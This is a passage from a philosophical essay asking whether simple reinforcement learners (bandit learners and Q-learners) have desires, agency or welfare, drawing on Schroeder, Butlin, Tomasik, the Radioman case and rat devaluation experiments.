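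Daniel Dennett took a bolder position than McCarthy. He held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways people can reliably predict by ascribing them. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. He ruled out a lectern because supposing that it wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what everyone could already predict. On his view, a thermostat and a person differ in how rich and specific the useful ascriptions are. The stance works fairly well for a Q-learner, since a passerby could predict its route home by guessing that it wants to get there. It works less well just after someone makes getting home worthless, because the learner keeps heading there for a while.

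McCarthy and Dennett give only limited support to the view that simple learners have desires, because they judge an ascription of desire by how useful it is to the people who make it. Schroeder, by contrast, thinks desire is one particular mechanism. A thermostat doesn't learn from reward, so on his theory it has no desires, even if it is convenient to say that it wants the room at 20 degrees. This gives someone who accepts desires in bandit learners a good answer to the objection that almost everything would then have desires.

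### What a satisfied bandit learner is worth

The claim that simple learners have desires is harder to accept when combined with a common view of well-being, on which a life goes better to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied. If a bandit learner desires a reward, then each reward makes its life go a little better. Someone could then do good very easily by running bandit learners whose levers always give a reward.

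The size of the benefit is also hard to make sense of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a learning-based theory can measure the strength of a desire by how much learning its apparent satisfaction would cause. Suppose a programmer changes the Q-learner's reward for eating from 1 to 1,000. If the table starts empty, every prediction error and table entry becomes a thousand times larger, but the learner makes the same choices. If satisfying stronger desires does more good, the programmer has multiplied the learner's welfare by a thousand just by changing one number. A defender could instead measure a desire's strength relative to the learner's other desires, but if a learner had only one desire, that desire would have no defined strength.

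Tomasik (2014) reaches a similar conclusion by considering sentience. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, he argues that sentience comes in degrees, and that reinforcement learners capture, in simplified form, important operations of animal minds that bear on an animal's well-being. He concludes that current learners deserve very small but nonzero moral consideration. He adds that even someone who thinks sentience is all or nothing should give some probability to learners having experiences that matter.

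Tomasik's main reason for believing that sentience comes in degrees is that brains changed gradually over evolution. If sentience had switched on all at once, some wholly unconscious parents must have had a fully conscious child, even though parents and children differ very little. This is a good argument against a sudden jump, but it does not show that everything with one ingredient of a mind is a little sentient. Sentience could come in degrees and still be entirely absent from some of these systems. The claim that reward learning bears on well-being is also open to doubt, partly because, as Tomasik notes in an earlier essay, learning and liking are separate processes in the brain, and people learn skills such as buttoning a shirt without being aware of it.

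In that essay, Tomasik says that present learners matter far less than animals, including insects, but may add up to something significant in large numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that one learner's welfare counts one ten-millionth as much as a mouse's. A million learners would then matter a tenth as much as one mouse, and 100 billion would matter as much as 10,000 mice. If the weight were one trillionth instead, 100 billion learners would matter only a tenth as much as one mouse. Nobody knows how to find out which weight is closer to the truth.

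It is also unclear what to count. Tomasik asks whether 50 updates in a single batch are equivalent to 50 updates one after another. The sign of the reward raises a similar problem. He describes a scientist who punishes a small creature whenever the pole on its back tips, then reveals that the creature is a rectangle in a software library. Its reward is 0 while the pole is nearly upright, −1 for a moderate tilt and −1,000 for a fall. If every run has the same length, adding 1,000 to each reward removes all the negative values without changing the best way to balance the pole. It is hard to believe that this change could turn a life of suffering into a pleasant one.

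Another possible objection to this view is that it may make simple learners open to blame. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, and someone can deserve blame for acting badly out of a lack of concern for what is right. Altehenger and colleagues apply this to Tesber, which runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would reduce its profit. They conclude that Tesber is blameworthy, in the sense that the act warrants disapproval of Tesber itself. Sripada argues that no agent of this kind is truly responsible, because its reward function comes from outside and its learning cannot revise it. Someone who thinks simple learners have desires could accept Sripada's argument and deny that they are blameworthy. But if people are reinforcement learners too, as he thinks plausible, his argument implies that they aren't truly responsible either.

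### Separating desire from welfare

Most people who accept that simple learners have desires will want to deny that they have welfare. They could say that satisfied desires benefit only conscious beings. This excludes the bandit learner, if it is not conscious, while still allowing that a mother benefits from the success of a daughter she has lost touch with. But the mother never feels this benefit, so it is hard to explain why it should depend on her being conscious. Requiring consciousness also does not fully avoid Tomasik's arithmetic, because anyone who gives a bandit learner a one-in-a-billion chance of being conscious must still multiply that chance by a very large number.

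Another option is to require a richer sort of desire. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, distinguishes affective desires, which involve pleasure and displeasure, from goal states, which he thinks many philosophers confuse with them. If only affective desires count towards welfare, then no one has shown that a table of numbers has any desires that count. But Schroeder himself argues that in mild depression pleasure fades more than desire. A depressed father may still want his children to do well while taking little pleasure in it, and this proposal would count his success in helping them less, or not at all, towards his own welfare.

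Requiring beliefs and plans as well would not settle the matter either. In *Invertebrate Minds* (2007), Carruthers argued that navigating insects and spiders have beliefs, desires and plans, and that moral theorists must therefore explain why individual insects have no moral claims on us. Someone who thinks planning gives a creature moral claims would have to accept that these insects have them or find another reason to deny it.

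One could also deny that satisfying desires is what makes a life go well. Someone might hold that only pleasure does, or that friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them. On either view, a bandit learner could have many satisfied desires without being better off. But this changes the account of human welfare to deal with a small program, and the pleasure view implies that a man whose friends secretly despise him is no worse off for it if he never finds out.

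Appealing to pleasure is especially awkward for someone who accepts the rest of Schroeder's theory. According to the review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder thinks pleasure is consciously sensing a greater increase in the satisfaction of one's desires than one expected. A bandit learner's prediction error comes close to measuring that difference. To deny that the learner has pleasure, a follower of Schroeder has to insist that the sensing be conscious, which raises the same doubts about which systems are conscious.

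## The view that this verdict refutes the theory

Someone who cannot believe that a few lines of code want anything may decide that the fault lies with the theory. The argument is a reductio with two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the reward-based theory is true, a bandit learner desires something.
2. A bandit learner desires nothing.
3. So the reward-based theory is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the theory has to deny one of them. Premise 1 is doubtful as it stands, because the theory requires representation, and a bandit learner that receives a bare number may not represent anything. But a critic can repair it by changing the example to a small robot. The robot is controlled by the Q-learner that computes its own reward, and it has a light sensor to record which of two rooms it is in. The sensor can be wrong, which is one of Schroeder's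 marks of a representation. The robot still seems about as unlikely to want anything as the program did, so most of the dispute is about premise 2, or the same claim about the robot.

No one seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. The closest published objection is that the theory leaves out action and feeling. Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Bratman (1990), Brook (2006) and Latham (2006) for versions of it. Bratman wrote 14 years before Schroeder's book came out, so his target must have been an earlier theory, presumably Dretske's. Schroeder presents the objection as one about organisms, and it applies to programs only by extension.

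The objection applies unevenly to the two learners. A bandit learner pulls levers and comes to pull the better ones more often, but it seems to lack feeling. Philosophers who don't accept the reward-based theory also deny that desire requires both action and feeling. Action-based theorists treat feelings as inessential. Galen Strawson instead imagined the Weather Watchers, whom Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, describe as having feelings and desires but no dispositions to behave in any way. If either side is right, the objection has to be that something with neither action nor feeling has no desires. That doesn't apply to a bandit learner unless pulling levers doesn't count as action.

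Smithies and Weiss come closer to premise 2. They hold that a basic desire, one a person has for no further reason, is always a feeling of attraction or aversion or a disposition to have one. If a bandit learner feels nothing, then on this view it has no basic desires. However, they argue against action-based theories, not against Schroeder. They also allow for a wider class of motivational states that produce behavior in both conscious and unconscious creatures, and a bandit learner might have one of those.

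### Radioman, with and without learning

Their argument starts from a thought experiment by Warren Quinn (1993). Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss add that Radioman, as philosophers now call him, acts intentionally, though he sees nothing good in a radio's being on. He will enter a room if he believes it contains radios, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives.

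Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, credit Quinn with the intuition that Radioman has no desire to turn on radios. But in a passage that Smithies and Weiss quote, Quinn says he is "not at all sure" whether Radioman has this desire. He is sure only that Radioman's state gives him no reason to turn on radios.

Smithies and Weiss argue that Radioman has no basic desire to turn on radios. When he asks himself why he turns them on, he can find nothing to be said for it, and he even has to discover his disposition by watching what he does. They conclude that he has no reason to turn them on, and they hold that a basic desire always gives a person some reason to act. That last claim is open to challenge, because it implies that a sudden desire to drink a can of paint gives someone a reason to drink it. Smithies and Weiss accept this and say that the reason is usually outweighed.

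The original Radioman case does not refute the reward-based theory. As Pober explains, Arpaly and Schroeder do not think that a disposition to act is enough for a desire, so they need not say that Radioman wants the radios on. A modified case that Pober mentions in a footnote is harder for the theory. In this version, Radioman's reward system generates the kind of signal that the theory requires for desire when he turns on a radio, but he is otherwise the same as in the original.

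Pober defers the case to another paper, but it is easy to fill in. Suppose Radioman is in a room with two radios. One comes on whenever he presses its switch, and the other comes on only a quarter of the time. Nothing in Quinn's description implies that the original Radioman would learn to prefer the reliable one. In the modified Radioman, seeing a radio come on contributes to a learning signal. His estimates for the two switches move towards 1 and 0.25, as a bandit learner's would, and he comes to try the reliable radio first. He also starts going to rooms where he has found radios before. He still takes no pleasure in any of this and sees no point in it, but on the reward-based theory he now has an intrinsic desire for radios to be on.

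The learning signal doesn't seem to supply what the original Radioman lacked. If he has no desire because he sees nothing good in what he does, then the modified one has none either. Smithies and Weiss's argument also applies to the modified Radioman, because he cannot detect the signal by reflection, and it would not count in favor of turning on radios if he could. He is a better counterexample than a bandit learner because a defender of the theory cannot reply that he represents nothing, since he is a man with beliefs about radios and explosives.

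Schroeder's defenders can answer that Radioman has something wrong with his brain. The reward system normally also causes pleasure and draws attention, so if "nothing else" happens in him, those connections must have failed. People readily accept that a depressed father still wants his children to do well after the pleasure has gone. The comparison helps a little, but the father would presumably insist that his children's happiness matters, and Radioman would not say that about radios.

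A bolder reply, which Pineda-Oliva (2021) gives in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, is that even the original Radioman has a desire. He argues that the case puzzles people only because the action has no purpose beyond itself. Someone may follow a bird's flight just for the sake of it, and there is little doubt that they want to. He also imagines an evil demon who gives a man a disposition to be in noisy places. The man turns on radios, opens the windows to let in the traffic noise and sings aloud, and it seems natural to say that he wants noise. Pineda-Oliva compares a Radioman who says he detests turning on radios to an addict who says she detests drugs while taking them, because she wants the drug and also wants not to want it.

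The bird example helps little, because Pineda-Oliva concedes that the person watching may see some good in it. The noise example is better, although it may persuade mainly because the man does so many different things for the same end. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, whose chapter Lauria and Deonna summarize, also reject the usual lesson from Radioman. They argue that a belief that it is good to turn on every radio would be as bizarre as the behavior, so adding the belief would not make him easier to understand. They suggest that he lacks wider dispositions, such as a disposition to form long-term plans.

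With the experts this divided, Radioman is a shaky basis for a claim about programs. His urge is also strange partly because it is unconnected to everything else he cares about, whereas a Q-learner has no other concerns and its whole table serves its one reward. This could mean that a Q-learner is a better candidate for desire than Radioman, or that something with no other concerns has no concerns at all. The intuition about Radioman does not help decide which.

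### Butlin's two conditions

The more useful lesson Butlin draws from Radioman is that having a goal is not enough for having a desire. His paper *The agency in language agents* (2024) is about programs that combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software for storing memories and goals. In one example, such programs control 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* describes how these programs store their beliefs, desires and plans in files as ordinary sentences and use them to plan. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin agrees that the Smallville characters are agents and that they represent goals, but he doubts that these goals are desires.

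He adds two conditions. The first is that desires must serve practical reasoning, meaning that the process that selects actions counts as successful to the extent that those actions promote the agent's objectives. The second is that the agent must acquire and modify its desires in ways that tend to make them cohere. People's desires tend to cohere because a common reward signal underlies them all, frustration moves people to revise desires that conflict, and people can endorse or repress a desire on reflection. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers fix their goals. The characters do reflect, but only on their memories.

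The two simple learners do better on practical reasoning than one might expect. A language model's training makes it good at predicting the next piece of text, so it is an open question whether it has also learned to pick actions because they promote a goal. There is no such doubt about a bandit learner, because its update rule is there to make higher-reward choices more likely, and settling on a worse lever is a failure to do that. But the goals of standard reinforcement learners are, as the slides put Butlin's view, only implicit in their reward signals, so there is no stated goal for any reasoning to start from.

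Writing the reward rule into the Q-learner does not fix this. After two runs, the learner in room A compares 0.225 with 0 and goes on to room B. It does not use the line of code that rewards eating to make this choice, and it would choose the same way if someone had just deleted that line. Yet on the reward-based theory, the desire lies in that line, so the supposed desire affects the choice only through what the learner has already learned. This is a reason to deny that the Q-learner has a desire, whereas merely insisting that programs want nothing gives no reason. It has less force against Pober's revised theory, which ties desire to expected reward, because the learner does choose by its expectations.

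Both learners fail the coherence condition. Suppose a programmer gives a Q-learner control of a lamp and writes two reward rules, one that adds 1 at every step when the lamp is on and another that does the same when it is off. The learner gets 1 at every step whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, all its estimates settle at 10 and its prediction errors disappear. Both rules stay in place, whereas a person who wanted the lamp on and also wanted it off would always have one desire frustrated, and would probably give one up.

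It is less clear whether Butlin has identified a requirement for desire or only a usual feature of human desires. A newborn's desire for food or touch is plausibly innate, so no process of fitting desires together produced it. Butlin might accept that newborns don't desire food, since a 2017 paper of his is called *Why hunger is not a desire*. But adults raise the same problem. If a surgeon implanted a love of jazz in a man overnight, complete with longing, pleasure and plans to go to concerts, the man would surely wake up wanting to hear jazz, even if the surgeon had paid no attention to his other desires. A weaker condition, that a desire must be open to revision in light of the agent's other desires, would avoid this problem, and the two learners would still fail it.

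In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent, so Butlin is probably right that coherence matters to agency. But that does not make coherence necessary for every desire. Pineda-Oliva observes that holding incompatible desires "almost defines the human condition". Butlin requires only a tendency towards coherence, but some people have very little such tendency.

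The practical-reasoning condition looks more like a real requirement, but it may exclude many animals as well as programs. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin thinks language agents are a step closer to having desires than animals are, because language agents represent their goals, while animals' goals are only implicit. If desire requires an explicitly represented goal, many animals may have no desires. Plenty of people would find that harder to accept than the claim that a bandit learner wants something.

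### What the rival theories imply

If simple learners refute the reward-based theory, they may also refute some of its rivals. The table below applies the main theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to a trained bandit learner and a trained Q-learner.

| Theory | To desire P is | Bandit learner | Q-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple action-based | to be disposed to act so as to bring about P | Yes | Yes |
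| Action guided by belief | to be disposed to do what one believes will bring about P | Only if its estimates are beliefs | Only if its estimates are beliefs, and then for reward but not for food |
| Pleasure-based | to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that P | No, unless it feels | No, unless it feels |
| Good-based | for P to appear good | Only if a high estimate counts as appearing good | Only if a high estimate counts as appearing good |
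| Attention-based | to be disposed to have one's attention drawn to reasons for P | No | No |
| Holistic, by causal role | to be in a state with enough of desire's usual causes and effects | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Holistic, by interpretation | to behave in ways that make sense as desiring P | Perhaps, in a thin sense | Perhaps, since going on makes sense as a way of getting to eat |

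The simple action-based theory implies that both learners have desires, provided that picking a lever counts as an action. Arguably, it also implies that a thermostat has desires, which the reward-based theory does not. So a critic who rejects Schroeder's theory because it attributes desires to bandit learners can't fall back on the simplest version of the action-based theory, though most philosophers hold some version of it.

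More careful versions add beliefs. Pineda-Oliva requires less, since he thinks perceptions and memories can also guide a desire, and he wants his definition to allow for desires in animals. His definition might also count the Q-learner as having desires. But he distinguishes desires from habits. His habit of pacing when he answers the phone needs a particular trigger and always leads to the same behavior, while his desire to visit Canada can show itself in many situations and lead to many different actions. A trained Q-learner looks like a collection of habits, one for each situation. For example, it goes on in room A and eats in room B. Pineda-Oliva could therefore deny that it has desires without appealing to feeling.

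The good-based theory excludes the learners only if something must do more than attract a creature to appear good to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about rats, which seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. If a defender answers that being drawn to something is enough for it to appear good to a rat, they have to explain why a higher number in a table is not enough for a program. The obvious explanation is that the rat feels something, but then the theory excludes the learners for lacking feeling, as the pleasure-based theory does.

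On the causal version of the holistic theory, a state must play enough of a list of roles to be a desire, but nobody has settled how many are enough. The main roles are leading to action, to pleasure, to the belief that something is good and to attention to the reasons for it. A Q-learner has something like the first and none of the others, so it would fall short on almost any way of counting. The interpretive version is easier to satisfy, though Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a limit that could apply to it. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains their proposal that a thing has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behavior explain everything it does. This excludes a marionette but not a bandit learner, because a programmer who has no idea which lever gives the most reward cannot have steered the learner towards it.

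None of this shows that the reward-based theory is true. A critic could reject both it and the simple action-based theory, and hold instead that desire requires feeling. But the critic would need an argument for this that does not rest only on the intuition that the bandit learner desires nothing, since that intuition is in dispute.

### When an intuition can overturn the theory

Defenders of the theory treat the desires of simple learners as a discovery about a natural kind, like the discovery that whales are mammals. If they are right to do so, it may not matter much that premise 2 sounds obvious, though how much it matters depends partly on what a theory of desire is for. The blog post *theorizing about desire* (2008) distinguishes three possible aims: to match people's intuitive judgments, to predict and explain, and to pick out states with normative significance, so that satisfying them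 is good for people. Intuitively, someone who is tempted to eat a plastic apple because they think it is real desires to eat it, but a theory meant to identify what would be good for them should deny this.

A theory with the first aim has to fit intuitions about bandit learners. Schroeder's aim is closer to the second. His method still uses intuitions to supply the examples whose common cause scientists then look for. If a theory implied that a thirsty man reaching for a glass does not want to drink, it would no longer be a theory of desire, much as a chemist who concluded that lakes contain no water would no longer be talking about water.

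An intuition about a central case can therefore refute the theory. One such case is the hungry child in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Three Faces of Desire*, who seems to want the roll itself. The child is a more serious problem for Schroeder than any program, because people learn the word "desire" partly from examples like hungry children, and not from bandit learners.

Unusual cases can matter too, when the central ones leave open which kind a word refers to. Someone who points at gold rings might be picking out gold or metal. Similarly, the creatures people have in mind when they talk about desire learn from reward, but most of them presumably also have feelings, so "desire" might refer to all reward learning or only to the sort that gives rise to feeling. A brain scan of a person cannot settle this, because both descriptions fit the person. People's reluctance to apply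 the word to a bandit learner is then some evidence for the narrower kind. Pober notes that Griffiths, who developed this method for emotions, relied partly on the properties people already associate with a term, which leaves room for such evidence.

The verdict is not very good evidence because it depends so much on how someone describes the program. Many people would readily say that a robot wants to recharge if they were told it had learned to find its way back to its charger. If they were shown the same program as a table of three numbers, they might say that it obviously wants nothing. An objector has to explain why we should trust the second reaction over the first.

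Defenders could also follow Pober, who identifies a kind of mental state with a kind of brain state only within the relevant species. They could say that desire is reward learning in humans and in animals with similar brains, and make no claim about anything else. Premise 1 would then be false, and the reductio would fail. But the theory would no longer explain what desire is in general, and the same question would arise for intelligent aliens with quite different brains.

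Finally, both premises may be true, but in different senses of "desire". Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioral sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. A bandit learner might want a payoff in something like the behavioral sense without being attracted to anything. If premise 1 uses the behavioral sense and premise 2 means genuine attraction, the conclusion does not follow.

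Arpaly and Schroeder would have trouble using this reply, because they equate caring about something with intrinsically desiring it. The modified Radioman meets all their conditions for an intrinsic desire, yet it would be very odd to say that he cares about radios.

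## The view that desire requires acting for later outcomes or planning

The modified Radioman learns from reward but still seems to have no desire for radios, so reward learning may be only part of what desire requires. Perhaps a learner must also act for the sake of later rewards, which a Q-learner does but a bandit learner does not. Or perhaps it must also plan by predicting what its actions will lead to, which would exclude the Q-learner too.

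Most of the philosophers who draw these distinctions are writing about agency or goals rather than desire. Their distinctions apply to desire only if only agents can have desires. Strawson's Weather Watchers are a reason to doubt that, because they have desires but no disposition to do anything. The assumption is more plausible for programs, because the Weather Watchers at least have feelings, while a program that neither felt nor acted would have very little that anyone could call a desire.

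### Dretske's conditions for action

Dretske had a theory of action as well as a view about desire. As Butlin sets it out, something that a system does is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system has learned to produce the behavior when it is in that state.
3. It learned this partly because of the correlation.

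Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, they taste good, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would rarely have led to food, and the connection would probably not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, and is even willing to call it a belief.

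The learning requirement excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Both have internal states that correlate with their surroundings and cause a response, but neither learned to respond that way. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count for more than evolution or design. Räz (2016) suggests an answer in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*. An agent must control what it does, and the mechanism behind its behavior becomes its own, rather than its designer's, only through learning. Agency in Räz's sense requires neither reasons nor intentions.

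A Q-learner with a sensor for its room meets all three conditions. The sensor's reading correlates with the room, and the learner learns to go on when the reading is A because going on in room A leads to food. The bandit learner arguably doesn't meet them all, because it is only ever in one situation and so none of its states can indicate which situation it is in. Its estimates do come to match the levers' rewards, but the programmer wrote in the rule that it pulls the lever with the highest estimate, so it didn't learn to do that.

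Butlin thinks the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet also meets them. AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 that learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity inside it comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, it learns to output "panda" when the pattern occurs. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It has a function, but having a function isn't enough to make something an agent, since a heart has one too.

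### Acting for the sake of a later reward

AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so nothing it does now can improve its position later. Butlin bases his account of agency on this difference. On his account, an agent must respond selectively to its inputs because of a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value. He means that information about which inputs follow from which outputs influences the learning, and that the learning serves to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

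The Q-learner in the two rooms qualifies, because moving on from room A gains value only because it leads to room B. According to Butlin, bandit learners generally do not qualify, because pulling a lever never changes the situation. A bandit learner can maximize its reward without exploiting the effect of one pull on the next choice.

On this account, whether something is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. Suppose a programmer records what the trained Q-learner does in each room and uses the records as labeled examples to train a second program, as AlexNet was trained. The second program would behave exactly like the first, but Butlin would deny that it is an agent, because its own learning took no account of what its actions would lead to. A trained Q-learner whose table the programmer has frozen is still an agent, because past learning of the right kind still explains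 what it does. The Q-learner also becomes an agent gradually. It left room A by chance in its first two runs, and starting with the third it left because of what it had learned.

On Butlin's account, planning isn't enough for agency. A program that is given a complete map of the rooms and calculates the best route doesn't count as an agent, because it has learned nothing. Planning isn't necessary either, since Butlin counts the Q-learner as an agent even though it doesn't plan.

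Butlin says that his "goals" are not what a person has in mind when acting, and that he is not drawing the psychologist's distinction between goal-directed and habitual behavior. He doesn't say here whether Q-learners desire anything. Anyone applying his own distinction to desire has to argue that wanting something involves being able to take steps towards it. This is plausible, since it would be odd to say that a creature wanted food if it only ever learned to do things that brought food immediately.

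### A Q-learner with only one situation

A simple example is a world with one situation and two levers, where one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Each pull returns the learner to the same situation. If a Q-learner in this world has a discount factor of 0.9, the good lever's value Q must satisfy Q = 1 + 0.9Q, so it settles at 10. The bad lever's value settles at 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9. A bandit learner's values for the same levers would settle at 1 and 0.

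Both of the Q-learner's values include the same 9 for the prospect of facing the levers again, so this amount cannot favor either lever. After first pulling the good lever, each program always ranks it higher. With the same exploration rule and the same random numbers, the two programs would make the same choice every time.

If the capacity to learn to act for later rewards makes something an agent, then this Q-learner is one, since the same code would learn its way through the two rooms. The bandit learner lacks that capacity in any surroundings. Butlin sees some attraction in this approach but prefers to ask what actually caused the behavior. In the world with one situation, expected future reward never causes the Q-learner to choose one lever over the other, so on his approach it does not seem to be an agent. It would become one if someone moved it to the two rooms and let it learn there.

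So a program's agency would depend partly on the world in which it learned. That may be acceptable for agency, which is plausibly a relation between a creature and its surroundings. *Agency and goal-directed choice* (Liljeholm, 2021) proposes an index of agency that depends on surroundings even more directly. It measures how much the results of one action differ from those of another. Two actions score 1 bit if each is certain to bring a different result, and 0 if they bring the same results with the same probabilities. The index leaves out reward because what a creature finds rewarding keeps changing. If one lever gives a rat food and another gives it water, the rat can satisfy whichever need is greater at the moment. It cannot do so if each lever gives food half the time and water half the time, though both arrangements may be equally good for it on average.

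Liljeholm reports evidence that people care about this kind of control. When participants chose between gambling environments, a model that counted control as an extra reward predicted their choices better than models based on money alone. But the index doesn't support Butlin's line. If getting a coin and getting nothing count as different results, the two levers score 1 bit, the same as going on and stopping in room A.

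It is harder to accept that desire depends on the world in this way. A woman choosing between two chocolates, with nothing further at stake, surely wants the one she takes, and it would be strange if that depended on whether some choices affect which options come later. A defender of the line could reply that what matters is her history of acting for later rewards, or the capacity it gave her. But if the capacity is enough, the Q-learner with two levers has it too, so the defender would have to say that it desires something while an identically behaving bandit learner does not.

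The discount factor raises a related difficulty. If γ is 0, a Q-learner ignores later reward and uses the bandit rule in every room. If γ is 0.01, the value of going on from room A will approach 0.01, which is more than the 0 for stopping, so the learner learns to go on for the sake of the food. On this view, then, raising γ by 0.01 is enough to make the program an agent. The increase does change what the program can learn to do, but few people who doubt that the bandit learner wants anything will be persuaded that it gives the program desires.

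### Devaluation experiments in rats

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), psychologists who study whether animals act on beliefs and desires, set a higher threshold in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*. They hold that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if there is experimental evidence that the action depends on a belief about its result and a desire for that result. Without such a standard, they argue, people will find intentions everywhere, even in sunflowers turning to the light.

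The devaluation test provides evidence of this kind. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the second food. During the test, pressing brought no food, so the rats could not learn then that it led to something unpleasant. The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. A general effect of the treatment could not explain this difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

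The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing the lever brought this food and that this food was now disgusting. A stored value for pressing could not have produced the difference, because neither group had pressed the lever since acquiring the aversion.

Later experiments showed that making an animal ill after it eats a food does not always stop it from working for that food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the earlier technique, in which experimenters inject rats with lithium chloride after they eat to make them sick. In several studies, rats kept pressing a lever for sugar solution after it had been paired with sickness only once, unless they first had a chance to taste it again. They apparently had to find out that they now disliked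 it. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

Balleine and colleagues then tested rats on a sequence resembling the two rooms. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to get sugar solution by performing two actions in order. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and half did the reverse. After one session with sugar, half of the rats received the injection immediately and the rest six hours later, too late for them to connect the sickness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first about as often. In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and then half tasted the sugar again while the other half had water. Tasting the sugar reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

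Balleine and colleagues conclude that signs of approaching reward directly influence the action closest to the reward, while the earlier action depends on the reward's value as the animal has experienced it. A Q-learner would not reproduce the second result. Tasting the sugar outside the sequence could change its entry for drinking, but its entry for the first action would stay the same until it repeated the sequence.

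*Why Hunger is not a Desire* (Butlin, 2017) uses incentive learning to distinguish desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, and counts this distinction as an advantage over Schroeder's theory. Heyes and Dickinson describe a finding that might motivate the distinction. Hungry rats that are made thirsty instead should want sugar solution more, relative to dry food, but the change affected what they worked for only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty.

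### The devaluation test in the two rooms

Suppose the food goes bad after the Q-learner's second run, so that eating brings a reward of −1. The programmer puts the learner directly into room B for two meals, as an experimenter might feed a rat away from the lever, and then puts it back in room A.

| Event | Value of eating in B | Value of going on from A | Value of stopping in A |
|---|---|---|---|
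| End of the second run | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0 |
| First bad meal | −0.125 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Second bad meal | −0.5625 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Arriving in B on the next trip from A | −0.5625 | −0.141 | 0 |

The first bad meal produces a prediction error of −1 − 0.75, or −1.75, and the learner adds half of this to the entry for eating. The second bad meal lowers that entry to −0.5625. Neither meal involved leaving room A, so the entry for going on stays at 0.225. Back in A, the learner compares 0.225 for going on with 0 for stopping, and goes on to the bad food. The rule lowers the entry for going on, to about −0.141, only when the learner arrives in B. From then on, the learner prefers to stop.

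A planner would stay in A from the start. It has learned from the two meals that eating in B brings −1, so it calculates a value of −0.9 for going on and 0 for stopping.

More training makes the Q-learner slower to adjust. If its entries had reached 1 for eating and 0.9 for going on, two bad meals would lower the entry for eating to −0.5, and the learner would then make two more trips to B before it would choose to stop. Rats may show a similar effect. López, Soto and Bura (2016) note that pressing may become habitual after enough training, so that devaluation no longer reduces it, although they also cite a study with contrary evidence.

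An animal's failure on the test is not conclusive. Heyes and Dickinson warn that the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing, for example by making rats thirsty without letting them try the drink while thirsty. With the Q-learner, anyone can inspect the table and confirm that nothing in it connects the action of going on with food.

The result also adds to a problem for the reward-based theory, which is that a reward rule affects a Q-learner's choices only through past learning. If the learner's own rule now gives −1 for eating in B, the theory implies that the learner is averse to eating there, yet it still walks to the food. People sometimes act against their aversions too, so the case doesn't refute the theory.

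Heyes and Dickinson also discuss a test of belief on which the simple learners do better than pigeons. A pigeon has learned that a small visual signal comes before food, and it pecks at the signal. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks. The pigeon gradually stops, so the signal comes before food again, and the pecking resumes. One bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. A bandit learner choosing between pecking and waiting would try both, find that only waiting brought a reward, and then peck only when exploring. It can therefore learn which of its actions brings reward, but unlike the rats, it cannot use new information about the food to revise the value of an action without repeating it.

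### Whether planning is acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners can have minimal agency, and that those that use a model to search ahead can do something more, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The planner in room A has stored the fact that going on leads to bad food, and it stays because of that fact. Butlin is again discussing agency rather than desire, but on a traditional view in philosophy, a person's reason for acting consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Anyone who accepts that view and grants that the planner acts for a reason has grounds to say that it has a desire.

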